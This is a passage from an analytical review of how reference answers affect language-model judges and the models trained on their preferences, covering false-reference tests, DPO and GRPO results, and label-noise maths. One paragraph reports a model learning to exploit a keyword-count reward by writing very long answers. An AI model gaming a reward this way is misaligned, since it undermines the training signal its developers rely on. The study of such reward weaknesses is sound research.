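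These figures are upper limits because the prompt also allowed the grade "not attempted", which neither follows the reference nor is true. That grade was probably rare, since the researchers had GPT-4o write each candidate to answer the question directly.

Accuracy against the truth also depends on how a judge overrides. This table splits the SciQ results by candidate, in per cent, with the false reference in the prompt. The figures for accepting the true answer and for accuracy against the truth are upper limits:

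| Judge and swap | Accepts the true answer | Accepts the matching false answer | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, random | 14.5 | 14.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o, plausible | 6.3 | 60.5 | 22.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, random | 76.9 | 47.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, plausible | 59.2 | 97.3 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5, random | 8.2 | 98.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5, plausible | 3.6 | 99.8 | 1.9 |

With random swaps, GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, apparently rejecting true answers because they contradicted the reference and false ones because they contradicted the facts. Its low adherence to the reference therefore didn't lead it to accept true answers, and it distinguished true from false answers no better than chance. Qwen-2.5-72B followed the reference less than GPT-4o did, but its judgments were more accurate because it still accepted most of the true answers. With plausible swaps, Qwen accepted most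 of the true answers and most of the false ones.

The judges in this experiment graded one answer at a time, but preference training needs a choice between two. Suppose a judge picks the answer it accepts, and flips a coin if it accepts both or rejects both. If it accepts the true answer with probability $t$ and the false one with probability $f$, the probability that it picks the true one is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - f}{2}$$

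This equals its average accuracy on the two separate grades. So with plausible false references, GPT-4o would prefer the true answer about 23% of the time if it built preference pairs this way, and GPT-5 about 2%. A judge that reads both answers together might behave differently, since seeing the true answer beside the false one could make it doubt the reference.

A judge with high adherence to its references therefore benefits from the knowledge they contain but also repeats their mistakes. Ideally it would follow only the correct references, but identifying those requires the knowledge that the references were meant to supply.

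SciQ understates the benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 follow references to very different degrees, but both scored about 99% on SciQ with true references because those references mostly matched the answers the models would have given without them. The benefit is much larger on questions a judge can't answer, as the BFF-Bench results showed.

### How often do references have to be right?

The trade-off implies a break-even point. Let $p$ be the share of references that are correct. Let $c$ be the judge's accuracy against the truth with a correct reference, $w$ its accuracy with a wrong one, and $n$ its accuracy with none. A judge that always has a reference in its prompt is then right with probability $pc + (1-p)w$. References help when this is higher than $n$, and solving for $p$ gives

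$$p > \frac{n - w}{c - w}$$

provided that $c$ is greater than $w$. If $n$ is greater than $c$, the right-hand side is greater than 1, and no set of references is good enough.

The plausible swaps on SciQ supply two of the three values. For GPT-4o, $c$ is 99.1% and $w$ is 22.9%. For GPT-5, they are 99.4% and 1.9%. Lee and colleagues didn't run the judges without references, so $n$ has to be assumed:

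| Assumed accuracy without a reference | Break-even for GPT-4o | Break-even for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 90% |
| 70% | 62% | 70% |

For GPT-5, the break-even point is almost the same as $n$. A judge that always follows its references is as accurate as they are, so references help only if they are right more often than the judge would be on its own. The break-even point is slightly lower for GPT-4o because it overrides some of the false references.

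The realistic value of $n$ depends on the questions. GPT-4o's own answers differed from SciQ's on 96 questions out of 1,000 and GPT-5's on 100, which might suggest a value near 90% for school science. This is weak evidence, since some of the differences are only in wording and answering a question is a different task from grading an answer. A value of 70% would suit harder material. At that value, GPT-4's references for MT-Bench, 37.5% of which were flawed, would have roughly no net effect on GPT-4o's judging and would make GPT-5's worse.

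The two judges differ more in how much accuracy they lose below the break-even point. If $n$ is 70% and only 60% of the references are right, GPT-4o's accuracy falls slightly, to 68.6%, while GPT-5's falls to 60.4%. If 95% of the references are right, the difference is small, with GPT-4o at 95.3% and GPT-5 at 94.5%.

All of these are averages, and a set of references can help on average but hurt on some kinds of question. A developer whose references are 95% correct would still do better to leave them out on easy questions that the judge gets right 98% of the time. The formula also weights every error equally, which may not be appropriate if some errors do more damage than others.

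### Real errors may do less damage, or be harder to notice

In the experiment, the false candidate always repeated the false reference's mistake, which is the worst case for a judge that follows references. In practice, the wrong answer may contain a different mistake, and then neither answer matches the reference. GPT-5 would probably reject both, so its choice between them would be wrong about half the time instead of almost always.

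If wrong answers repeated the reference's mistake one time in five, $w$ for GPT-5 would be about 40% instead of 1.9%, and the break-even points would fall from 90% to 84% and from 70% to 50%. The one-in-five share is an assumption. The share should be higher when the same model, or a closely related one, writes both the references and the answers.

The researchers kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges thought it was correct. This guarantees the conflict they wanted to study, between a judge's own view and the reference, but it leaves out the mistakes that judges are most likely to share with whoever wrote the reference. GPT-4o would presumably override fewer of those, so its true $w$ may be lower than 22.9%. But it would often have judged such questions wrongly without a reference too, so following the reference would add fewer errors.

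Most references in ordinary use are probably right, or at least don't conflict with anything the judge knows, so overriding should be rare. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 reference-based verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and used its own knowledge. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the judge accepted an answer that treated the two children as unnamed. The researchers thought this was correct on one reading of the question and hard to fault. But the book calls the girl Sally, so a judge's own knowledge isn't always a safe replacement for the reference.

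The largest gap in the evidence is that the answers are short. A SciQ reference is a word or a short phrase and is either right or wrong. The reference for an open-ended request may contain ten statements, one of them false, along with a sensible structure and tone. A judge that followed it would usually still pick the better answer, so $w$ should be far higher than on SciQ. But one false statement among nine true ones is harder to notice than a wrong name. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to question answering.

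There is some evidence that wrong material also misleads judges of longer texts. In a test from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges received a plausible but wrong source document of the same length as the real one, and false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A source document isn't a reference answer, but with either one the judge has to decide whether a mismatch is due to an error in the answer or in the text it is checked against.

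## Do stronger references produce better-trained models?

The main evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with references from DeepSeek-V3. Both models clearly improved, but mostly from learning to imitate the references. Only one experiment varied the source of the references, and its results on the two benchmarks contradicted each other.

### Most of the gain came from copying the references

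The researchers scored the trained models on two sets of instructions, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. For each instruction, a language-model judge compares the trained model's answer with GPT-4's, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins. AlpacaEval has more open-ended instructions, while Arena-Hard has more coding and maths. For AlpacaEval, the researchers used the version of the score that corrects for answer length.

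For comparison, they ran DPO with three other ways of choosing the best and worst answers. ROUGE and BERTScore measure how similar each answer is to the reference. ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, doesn't use the references. The scores below include the published intervals for Arena-Hard in brackets. The AlpacaEval intervals extend at most 0.7 points either way.

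| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 (25.3–28.8) | 14.4 | 23.4 (21.3–25.5) |
| DPO with ArmoRM, no imitation | 49.2 | 40.4 (38.0–42.8) | 32.6 | 58.6 (56.3–61.2) |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 (40.1–44.5) | 48.8 | 56.5 (54.2–58.6) |
| Imitation, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 (49.9–54.6) | 50.9 | 67.4 (65.4–69.9) |
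| Imitation, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 (50.2–54.9) | 55.3 | 64.5 (62.2–67.1) |
| Imitation, then DPO with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 (57.9–59.3) | 66.8 | 72.2 (70.0–74.3) |
| Imitation, then DPO with a reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 (51.6–56.4) | 65.1 | 71.8 (69.7–73.9) |
| Imitation, then DPO with a reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 (55.9–61.3) | 70.0 | 74.1 (71.7–76.1) |

Llama's AlpacaEval score rose by 48.1 points over the whole pipeline. Imitation added 28.9 points, DPO with a reference-free judge added 13.6, and putting the reference in the judge's prompt added the last 5.6. In the other three columns, this last step added 4.9, 4.9 and 2.3 points. Across all four, it accounts for 5% to 16% of the total gain.

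The two ArmoRM rows differ mainly in whether the model had first imitated DeepSeek-V3's answers, since ArmoRM chose the training pairs in both. Imitation raised the final AlpacaEval score by 24.7 points for Llama and 34.2 for Qwen, and the Arena-Hard score by 18.2 and 13.6. The effect of imitation therefore persists after DPO, even when the references play no part in choosing the pairs.

The way references are used to choose preference pairs also matters. On AlpacaEval, models trained on pairs chosen by ROUGE or BERTScore did much worse than models trained on pairs chosen by a judge that saw no reference, even though both metrics compared responses with DeepSeek-V3's full text. Pairs chosen by a reference-guided judge worked about as well as ArmoRM's for Llama and somewhat better for Qwen. This is a good result for the reference-guided method, since ArmoRM needed preference data for its training.

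The benefit of adding a reference to the judge's prompt is less certain on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard intervals with and without a reference overlap for both models, and by a lot for Qwen. Because both judges received the same instructions, a paired test might still find a difference, but 2.3 points is weak evidence of one.

The AlpacaEval intervals are probably too narrow. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and if each comparison were a plain win or loss, a score of 73% would have an interval of about three points either way. ArmoRM's Arena-Hard interval for Llama also looks like a misprint, since every other interval on that benchmark is about three times as wide. The intervals seem to cover only the benchmark comparisons, not the variation from training the same model again with a different random seed. For each method, the researchers also tried several values of the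 DPO setting $\beta$ and reported the best, whose lead over the other values is usually partly luck.

### Coding and maths improved the most

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the benchmark instructions into four types: coding and maths, information seeking, reasoning and planning, and creative tasks. Reference guidance substantially improved both models on coding and maths. It helped Llama considerably on creative tasks, but Qwen less.

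The researchers suggest that references are harder to use on open-ended tasks, and that a judge needs more extensive tuning to use them there, which Llama had received and Qwen had not. This is plausible, but it rests on two models that differ in many other ways. The coding and maths result fits the BFF-Bench findings better, since a 7- or 8-billion-parameter judge gets many of these problems wrong.

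The split by task type doesn't explain the overall scores very well, though. If references help most with coding and maths, they should help more on Arena-Hard, which has more of both, but in the main runs the gain from references was larger on AlpacaEval for both models. The two benchmarks use different judges and scoring methods, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

The most consistent improvement came on tasks where developers can often check answers with a program, which is also slightly disappointing because the researchers designed the method for tasks without such checks.

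### Changing the writer of the references

To test whether the method depends on a strong model writing the references, the researchers repeated the Llama training with references from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model than DeepSeek-V3.

| Stage | DeepSeek-V3, AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval | Gap | DeepSeek-V3, Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
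| Imitation | 53.9 | 28.7 | 25.2 | 42.2 | 40.7 | 1.5 |
| Then DPO, reference-free judge | 67.5 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 53.8 | 41.7 | 12.1 |
| Then DPO, reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 44.4 | 28.7 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 0.4 |

On AlpacaEval, it made a large difference which model wrote the references. The final gap between training with DeepSeek-V3's references and with GPT-4o-mini's was 28.7 points, and it was already 25.2 points after imitation, before any judge had compared answers. With GPT-4o-mini's references, the full pipeline reached 44.4, below both the model that had only imitated DeepSeek-V3 (53.9) and the Llama trained directly with DPO using ArmoRM, without references (49.2).

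On Arena-Hard, the final models are practically tied at 58.7 and 58.3. Someone who looked only at this benchmark would conclude that the cheaper, weaker writer was just as good.

The gain from reference guidance was also larger with DeepSeek-V3's stronger references on AlpacaEval, but smaller on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval, using the reference-guided judge instead of the reference-free one added 5.6 points with DeepSeek-V3's references and 1.8 with GPT-4o-mini's, as we would expect if better references make better judges. On Arena-Hard, it added 4.9 points with DeepSeek-V3's references and 16.6 with GPT-4o-mini's.

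I don't take the 16.6 as evidence that weak references give good guidance, because the reference-free score of 41.7 is oddly low. Reference-free DPO had added between 11.6 and 16.3 points in all four of the main comparisons, and it added 13.9 to this model on AlpacaEval, but it added only 1.0 on Arena-Hard. If it had added 11.6 there, as it did with DeepSeek-V3's references, the model would have scored 52.3 and reference guidance would have added 6.0 points, close to the usual amount. A poor choice of $\beta$, an unlucky run or a misprint could each produce such a low score. The researchers give no intervals for this experiment.

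Copying DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o-mini helped Llama far more on AlpacaEval than on Arena-Hard. Copying GPT-4o-mini raised Llama's Arena-Hard score by 13.6 points, and copying DeepSeek-V3 raised it by 15.1. On AlpacaEval, the gains were 3.7 and 28.9 points. If DeepSeek-V3's references were better mainly because they were more often correct, the difference should show up on coding and maths, and therefore on Arena-Hard. Since it appears mostly on AlpacaEval, the more open-ended benchmark, it looks more like a difference in style, or in what the AlpacaEval judge favours, but nobody has tested this.

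Shi and colleagues conclude that higher-quality references yield better results and that the method still helps with weaker ones. The method does help with weaker references on both benchmarks, although there is doubt about the 41.7. Higher-quality references yield better results only on AlpacaEval, and even there the finding is mostly about what to imitate.

### The two missing runs

We can't tell from the experiment how much a better reference for the judge contributes, because the reference writer changed at both the imitation and judging stages.

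A crossed design would separate the source of the texts to imitate from the source of the judge's guide. Four of its six cells already exist. The table gives the AlpacaEval score first, then Arena-Hard:

| Model imitated | No guide | DeepSeek-V3 as guide | GPT-4o-mini as guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5 / 53.8 | 73.1 / 58.7 | missing |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 / 41.7 | missing | 44.4 / 58.3 |

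Within a row, the candidates and the judge can be exactly the same, so only the guide differs. Write $Y_{ig}$ for the score of a model that imitated source $i$ and had a judge with references from source $g$, with $D$ for DeepSeek-V3 and $M$ for GPT-4o-mini. The published gap then splits into two parts:

$$Y_{DD} - Y_{MM} = (Y_{DD} - Y_{DM}) + (Y_{DM} - Y_{MM})$$

The first bracket is the effect of a better guide, and the second is the effect of better texts to imitate. The run for $Y_{DM}$ is missing, but we can roughly bound it if we assume that GPT-4o-mini's references are no worse for the judge than having none and no better than DeepSeek-V3's. On AlpacaEval, $Y_{DM}$ would then lie between 67.5 and 73.1, so the guide would account for at most 5.6 of the 28.7 points and imitation for at least 23.1. The earlier results on false references show that the assumption can fail, but GPT-4o-mini's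 answers to ordinary instructions are probably right often enough for it to hold.

The other missing run, $Y_{MD}$, would help show whether the value of a guide depends on the judge that uses it. If a better guide helped a model that had imitated DeepSeek-V3 but not one that had imitated GPT-4o-mini, a single figure could not describe the guide's value.

These runs would take fairly little compute, because both sets of references already exist and each missing cell needs 600,000 judgments from a small model and one round of DPO. Repeating the runs would take more compute, but an effect of two to five points is hard to distinguish from luck in a single run. Each cell should therefore have several runs with different random seeds. The researchers should also choose $\beta$ on instructions outside the two benchmarks. It would be useful to add a column in which the judge sees references that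 belong to other instructions. If those helped as well, the gain would come from the prompt's wording and not from the references.

A column with human-edited references would directly address the main open question. An expert couldn't edit 60,000 references, but the experiment could use fewer instructions, as long as every column used the same ones.

### References that enter only through the reward

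Two other studies avoid part of this problem by skipping the imitation stage, so the reference influences training only through how answers are scored. Both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to an instruction and each answer is scored. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*BLEUBERI*, which scores answers by their word overlap with a reference, compares references by several writers. All the runs start from Qwen2.5-7B and train on the 1,000 instructions where that model's answers overlapped least with a reference. The average covers four benchmarks: MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench, a set of complex requests from real users.

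| Writer of the references | Arena-Hard, first version | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.2 | 34.3 |
| Existing dataset, part human | 30.9 | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 28.2 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 25.1 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.1 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1 | 34.6 |

The strength of the model that writes the references hardly predicts how well the trained model performs. References from Llama-3.1-8B, by far the weakest of the five models, produced a slightly better trained model than references from DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked highest of the five on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, but training on its references led to almost no improvement.

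Length is the most likely reason for Gemini's failure. Its references averaged about 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 300 for Claude's and 400 for o4-mini's and DeepSeek-V3's. When an answer of $c$ tokens is shorter than a reference of $r$ tokens, BLEU multiplies its score by $e^{1-r/c}$. A 250-token answer scored against a 670-token reference keeps only 19% of its score. In the study's main runs the model could write at most 512 tokens, and if the same limit applied here, even the longest answer would keep only 73%. This reward mostly trains a model to write more. A language-model judge wouldn't apply this formula, but the RefEval prompt also includes an instruction to compare answers with the reference on what they include, so an overlong reference might cause a milder version of this problem.

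The partly human-written references, from the public training set Tulu 3, gave the best result, beating even the five sources combined. People had written 45.2% of the Tulu 3 references in the pool of 50,000 instructions from which the researchers drew. *BLEUBERI* suggests that this human share contributed to the result. It may have, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because Tulu 3's human and machine references answer different instructions and no run used only one kind. The filter on the pool had also removed every Tulu 3 reference longer than 512 tokens. And the researchers seem to have picked the 1,000 instructions by overlap with the Tulu 3 references, which may have made the instructions especially suitable for training on those references.

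The scores for the four machine writers other than Gemini are also close, all within two points of one another. A difference of about one point is probably noise, because the run on Tulu 3 references averaged 45.3 with 1,000 instructions but 44.6 with 5,000, and more data shouldn't make the model worse.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* uses references more selectively. A language model reads each one, lists its key points, picks out the keywords for each point and writes small programs that check length and formatting. During training, an answer scores well if it contains the keywords in the right order and passes the checks. The researchers first had GPT-4o-mini write the references and prepare the checks, then replaced it with Llama-3-70B, which they consider less powerful. The student was Qwen2.5-3B, and the scores are averages over five benchmarks:

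| Training | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3-70B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 10,000 references | 26.7 | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Imitation, 100,000 references | 30.5 | 28.3 | 2.2 |
| GRPO with keywords and checks, 10,000 references | 31.1 | 28.9 | 2.2 |

Here, models trained with the better writer's references scored about two points higher, whether the references were used for GRPO or imitation. In the GRPO runs, Llama-3-70B also chose the keywords and wrote the checks, so part of its 2.2-point deficit may come from doing those tasks less well. But the imitation runs involve no checks and have nearly the same gap, so most of the deficit could come from the references.

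GPT-4o-mini is the stronger writer in this study but the weaker one in Shi and colleagues'. The effect is two points here and 25 points on AlpacaEval in their study, and the choice of benchmark may explain part of the difference. These studies don't suggest a general rule for how much a stronger writer improves its student.

More references per instruction helped only slightly. The keyword method normally uses three references. With only one, its average score fell from 31.1 to 30.7, mostly because its score on one benchmark, IFEval, dropped from 37.7 to 36.1.

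How the training used a reference mattered far more. On the same 10,000 instructions, a BLEU reward gave an average of 23.8, a reward based on the model's own probability of producing the reference gave 27.5, and the keyword method gave 31.1. Counting only how many keywords appeared, regardless of order, lowered the average to 17.8. This resembles the result for judges, where changing the prompt's wording had a larger effect than changing the writer.

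### Expert answers as a source of checklists

A third approach turns the reference into a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference and write between 7 and 20 criteria for a good answer to that question. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored answers against the list, and GRPO trained Qwen2.5-7B on the scores. One set of runs used 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with marking criteria by physicians, and tested the results on another 1,000:

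| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone, 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge with the reference, 1 to 10 | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Checklist written from a reference | 35.9% |

Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to a direct test of whether a reference in the judge's prompt helps the trained model. The reference added 7.8 points, more than in any of Shi and colleagues' main comparisons. The larger gain makes sense if GPT-4o-mini knows less about medicine than about the subjects of ordinary instructions, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

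Imitation came last in the medical run, but it supplied about half of the gain or more in Shi and colleagues' runs. The difference is probably due to the number and style of the answers. Shi and colleagues had 60,000 long, polished answers from one strong model, while the medical run had at most 3,500. Imitation also teaches a model to sound like its source, and a physician's brief answer may not cover everything on a marking sheet. A reference can therefore be a poor text to copy and still be a good guide for a judge, which is another reason to vary the two uses separately.

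Adding a reference also raised the score about as much as switching to a much better checklist writer. Without references, checklists from Qwen-7B led to a score of 31.9%, and those from GPT-4o to 34.2%. Checklists from o3-mini led to 32.4% without references and 35.9% with them. These runs didn't vary the quality of the reference, although Gunjal and colleagues note that the quality of the checklist depends on it.

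A reference with little detail may do less harm in this method than in direct comparison. One question in the study's science set asks why boric acid dissolves better in one solvent than another, with examples. The reference is a single sentence stating that the acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The checklist has seven entries, including the polarity of the two solvents and the chemical properties of the acid. The model that wrote the checklist must have supplied nearly all of this from its own knowledge. A judge that marked down everything beyond the reference would have penalised the same material.

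The physicians' checklists did no better than the ones written from references (34.8% against 35.9%). This compares human and machine criteria rather than references, but it is consistent with the BFF-Bench result that human authorship matters less than correct content.

### Why a more accurate judge may not train a better model

There is little evidence that judge accuracy predicts training benefit well enough to replace these expensive runs. If it did, developers could test references on a judge and train with the best ones.

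*BLEUBERI* used references written by five different models. For each writer, it measured how often BLEU agreed with human preferences and how well a student trained on that writer's references scored. The correlation between the two was 0.34, which the paper calls moderately strong. With only five points, this is almost no evidence of a relationship, because five pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation at least that far from zero more than half the time. Even at face value, 0.34 means that agreement explains about 12% of the variation in student scores.

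Shi and colleagues' results look slightly more encouraging. In their tests of untrained judges, references raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.9 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and Llama also gained more in training. But this compares only two models, and the judges used in training had first been trained by imitation, so they differed from the judges in the accuracy test.

In the medical study, judges with a checklist were more accurate than judges without one, and more accurate still when the checklist came from a reference. The trained models ranked in the same order. But the accuracy test measured whether judges preferred a practitioner-approved answer to a spoiled version of it. If the checklist came from that same approved answer, the test was easier than comparing two new answers.

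A more accurate judge may not improve training much, partly because a wrong verdict often does no harm. If the five answers in Shi and colleagues' pipeline have a clear order of quality, any two of the ten verdicts can be wrong and the preferred answer in the training pair will still be better than the rejected one. Raising a judge's accuracy from 80% to 90% may therefore change fewer training pairs than expected. The increase helps more if the errors are concentrated in certain instructions, where the judge gets nearly every verdict wrong.

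The test pairs also differ from the training pairs. Accuracy tests mostly use pairs of answers that differ enough for people to agree on which is better, and researchers often select such pairs deliberately. In training, all five answers come from one model and may be almost equally good. A judge that is accurate on the test pairs can therefore be close to guessing on the training pairs.

Then there is the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy ignores. Suppose that a method raises the model's average reward $J$ by following its gradient. Because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers, the gradient of $J$ is a covariance:

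$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\right] = \mathrm{Cov}\left(r(y),\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\right)$$

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so if the scores of the model's own answers barely vary, the gradient is small and training is slow, even when the judge ranks the answers correctly. Suppose three answers get better from first to last. One judge scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another scores them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The first judge orders all three pairs correctly and the second only two, but the second judge's scores vary about 38 times as much, so at the start the model could learn much faster from the less accurate judge.

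How much this matters depends on the training method. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so the first judge's tiny differences would count as much as large ones. DPO uses only which answer won. In both methods, the problem remains mainly when answers tie, as probably happened with the true-or-false verdicts in the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues. A reference could help a judge separate answers it would otherwise have scored alike. It could also lead the judge to score answers alike when it would otherwise have separated them, if they all differ from the reference equally.

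A final reason is that training changes the answers. A score can rank existing answers sensibly and still fail once a model learns to exploit it. The keyword count in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* failed this way because the model learned to write very long answers, which contain more keywords. An accuracy test on a fixed set of answers would have missed the problem, because none of them had been written to raise the count.

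### Model judges also score the trained models

Nearly all the scores in these studies also come from language-model judges. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to score AlpacaEval and GPT-4o to score Arena-Hard, and *BLEUBERI* used GPT-4.1-mini for all four benchmarks. In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to supply the training reward and to score the results, so a model that had learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly would have scored well even if its answers were no better.

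The benchmark scores seem to overstate the improvement. On AlpacaEval, the best reference-guided Llama beat GPT-4's answers 73.1% of the time, and it would be very surprising if an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 really gave better answers that often. Alibaba's own tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9 on the same benchmark, while Shi and colleagues' version scored 70.0. The gap was much smaller on Arena-Hard, where Alibaba's version scored 58.0 and theirs scored 74.1. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval, and a model trained twice on 60,000 of its answers can pick up its style more easily than its knowledge. AlpacaEval's correction for length doesn't remove any preference the judge has for a certain tone or layout.

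Simple favouritism towards a judge's own model family doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-4o-mini and both benchmark judges come from OpenAI, but the models trained on GPT-4o-mini's references did badly on AlpacaEval and well on Arena-Hard.

In a small human check for *BLEUBERI*, two of its authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the one trained with a reward model in 67.5% of the pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Where both had a clear preference, their kappa was only 0.34. These results broadly support the benchmarks, on which the two models scored similarly, but the check didn't compare references from different writers. A good start on that comparison would be a few hundred blind comparisons between Shi and colleagues' two final Llama models. People should easily notice the 28.7-point difference if it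 reflects better answers, but should be much less sure if AlpacaEval's judge was mostly responding to style.

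## How do errors in references pass into the trained model?

The training studies score a model's answers as a whole, so they can't show whether a particular mistake in a reference ended up in the model. The effect of a judge's errors on training depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the answers and mostly cancel out over many preference pairs. But if a judge keeps preferring answers that repeat a false claim in the reference, the error is systematic, and more training data strengthens it.

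### Random errors weaken the pull towards better answers

Suppose a judge gets a share $e$ of its labels wrong, regardless of what the answers contain. Let the margin $m$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, with the truly better answer as the preferred one. The margin is zero at the start of training and grows as the model shifts towards the better answer.

A correct label gives the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$. A wrong label swaps the two answers and gives $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average loss is therefore

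$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

The pull towards the better answer is the rate at which this loss falls as $m$ grows. Since the derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$, and $\sigma(m)+\sigma(-m)=1$, the pull is

$$-L'(m) = (1-e)\,\sigma(-m) - e\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - e$$

At a margin of zero, the pull equals $1/2 - e$, where $e$ is the judge's error rate. It is 1/2 when the labels are perfect and falls to zero when they are random. If the judge is wrong more than half the time, the pull is negative and training favours the worse answers.

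The pull weakens as the margin grows, and it vanishes when $\sigma(-m) = e$, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

At this resting margin, the model's implied probability that the better answer wins equals the judge's accuracy. At larger margins, the wrong labels lower the margin more than the correct labels raise it.

In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B judged 72.3% of comparisons correctly with the newer reference-free prompt and 77.5% with references:

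| Judging | Error rate | Initial pull | Resting margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | 0.277 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
| With references | 0.225 | 0.275 | 1.24 |

So a gain of 5.2 points in accuracy makes the initial pull 23% stronger and the resting margin 29% larger. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.96 means that the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's has grown about 15,000-fold since the start of training. For an answer of 300 tokens, that takes a shift of only about 3% per token. A single pass of DPO may still stop well short of the resting margin, so the initial pull is probably the more useful figure.

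### Training pairs have a different error rate

These figures illustrate the effect but don't predict the result of a training run. They come from benchmark pairs, which are probably easier to rank than training pairs. However, the pipeline keeps only the best and worst answers, which tends to lower the error rate.

A smaller case shows how much this selection can help. Take three answers with a clear order of quality, and let the judge compare all three pairs. Each verdict is right with probability $a$, independently of the others. The answers with the most and fewest wins form the training pair, and a random draw settles a three-way tie. The pair is then the right way round with probability

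$$a^3 + 2a^2(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}a(1-a)$$

At Llama's two accuracies, making three comparisons lowers the share of reversed pairs from 27.7% to 23.2% without references, and from 22.5% to 17.7% with them. Ten comparisons of five answers should remove more errors. But the calculation assumes that errors are independent, whereas a false reference affects many of an instruction's comparisons at once.

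### What happens when researchers flip the labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how wrong labels affect DPO. They trained T5-Large, a small model even in 2024, to summarise Reddit posts and continue conversations. A much larger reward model supplied the correct preferences, so they knew exactly how many labels they had corrupted. They then measured how often the trained model's answer beat the starting model's, according to the same reward model.

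When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong and did slight harm at 50%. This fits the formula, in which the pull is weak but positive at 45% and zero at 50%. Both of Llama's error rates are below 30%, where reducing the judge's error rate by five points would add less than five points to the win rate. A modern model may respond differently, perhaps with a steeper drop in win rate as errors increase.

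The researchers also tried three kinds of error: preferences flipped uniformly at random, preferences flipped more often when the answers were close, and noise added to the reward before choosing the preferred answer. At the same error rate, all three did similar damage. The researchers concluded that the rate of errors matters and the type doesn't. But none of the three types consistently favours a particular claim or style, so the result covers only random errors.

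A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't reduce the damage. Dropping the pairs with the least confident labels helped with some kinds of noise, but it might not help with false references, because they can make a judge confident in the wrong label.

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), preference accuracy after DPO fell from 63.63% to 55.23% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduces a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) still describes the errors by a single rate below one half, which can't represent a judge that is nearly always right except when a reference misleads it.

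Reinforcement learning has a corresponding threshold. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a checker that accepts or rejects single answers, using

$$J = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})$$

The model learns when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. If the checker makes both kinds of error at rate $e$, then $J = 1 - 2e$, which is twice the initial pull in DPO. Random errors mostly slow learning as long as $J$ stays positive.

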